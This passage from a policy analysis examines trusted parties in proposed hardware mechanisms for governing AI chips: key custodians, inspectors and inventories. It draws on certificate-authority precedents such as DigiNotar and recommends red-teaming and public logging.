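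| Trusted party | CNAS | RAND (Baker and colleagues) | IAPS | FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne; Aarne and Petrie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Named only | Examined | Named only | Examined |
| Key directory | Unmentioned | Named only | — | Named only |
| Signing-key custodians | Named only | Examined | — | Named only |
| Landmark operator | — | — | Named only | — |
| Clock | Unmentioned | Named only | Named only | Named only |
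| Inspectors | Named only | Named only | — | Named only |
| Inventory | Named only | Examined | — | Examined |

Baker and colleagues explain that a host can stop inspectors from spying by having its representatives accompany them. They don't say what would happen if an inspector filed a false report, which is why that grade is no higher.

No document in the table examines the key directory or the inspectors, though both support all three parts of the claim about chip 4471. The documents also share contributors, which makes the agreement between columns weaker evidence. CNAS (2024) announced its report as a collaboration with IAPS, and Baker and colleagues thank Aarne for feedback, who worked on the documents in the other three columns.

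### The case for the authors

Most of these documents propose something that nobody has built, so it would be unreasonable to expect a complete security plan from them. Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools in their catalogue of open problems hypothetical and speculative. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. Funding has also been limited. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in funding for hardware mechanisms to be announced in 2025.

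CNAS recommended that the US government set up red-teaming programmes, in which friendly experts try to break a system, and pay rewards for reported flaws. As a first step, it suggested a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips. Exporters would be able to rely on the mechanisms in more hostile countries only as the security improved. Baker and colleagues similarly recommended starting with pilot programmes, then having world-class experts attack the mechanisms, and only then moving to mass production.

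Such testing would fill a gap. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely hire leading research laboratories to attack their products. Intel said its own staff found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, and Nvidia had no programme to reward outsiders for finding vulnerabilities.

A prize for breaking chips would reveal little about the key directory, the inventory or the inspectors. Testers would need different exercises for those, such as asking the directory's staff to accept a false key or seeing whether inspectors notice a chip missing from the inventory. Testers can plan these exercises before the hardware exists, so the early stage of the field is a weaker reason for leaving the organisations unexamined than for leaving the chips untested.

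### When the key's custodian is a party to the dispute

A defender of the proposals could add that banks and certificate authorities have protected valuable keys for decades. They commonly keep the keys in dedicated hardware modules, require two or more employees to be present for sensitive operations, record what happens and hire outside auditors. A licensing body could adopt the same practices, which would hinder a thief or a single dishonest employee.

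These safeguards would help much less if the organisation itself wanted to misuse the key. Suppose a government controls a licensing body and wants a friendly company to receive licences it shouldn't have. Two employees attend, the camera records them and the module signs a valid licence, all according to procedure.

Web users are protected partly because outsiders can stop trusting a certificate authority. In 2011, intruders used a Dutch authority called DigiNotar to issue false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates after the fraud came to light, and the company soon went bankrupt. Its customers had to buy certificates elsewhere, which was inconvenient but possible.

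This remedy is much more expensive with AI chips. If the chips can't accept a new key, as with embedded off-switches, a regulator that stopped trusting the key's custodian would have to either accept the custodian's signatures or lose the use of the chips. Banks also operate under courts that can order repayment, but two governments in a dispute may not accept any common court, and nobody can reverse a training run that has already produced a model.

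The internet's domain-name system is a closer precedent because staff need credentials held by outside volunteers from several countries to operate its top-level signing key, and the public can watch them do it. But both sites that hold the key are in the United States. A similar arrangement for AI chips would probably need sites in rival countries, with no site able to sign alone. As with k-of-n approval of updates, this would make forgery harder but let some of the parties block a repair.

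Of the practices used for web certificates, public logging would transfer best to chips. Major browsers require new certificates to appear in logs that anyone can search, so a website's owner can discover a certificate it never requested. Chips could likewise reject any firmware, licence or directory entry that came without proof that it was in a public log. If a smuggled chip received a licence, rival governments could see the licence in the log and object. Several independent organisations would need to keep the log. Chip owners might not want competitors to learn how many chips they had.

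A log would deter a custodian from cheating in secret, but a government in an open dispute might sign the licences anyway. The parties would need to agree in advance on what their chips should do in that case. The fixed baseline that Aarne and Petrie propose for flexHEGs is one attempt at this.
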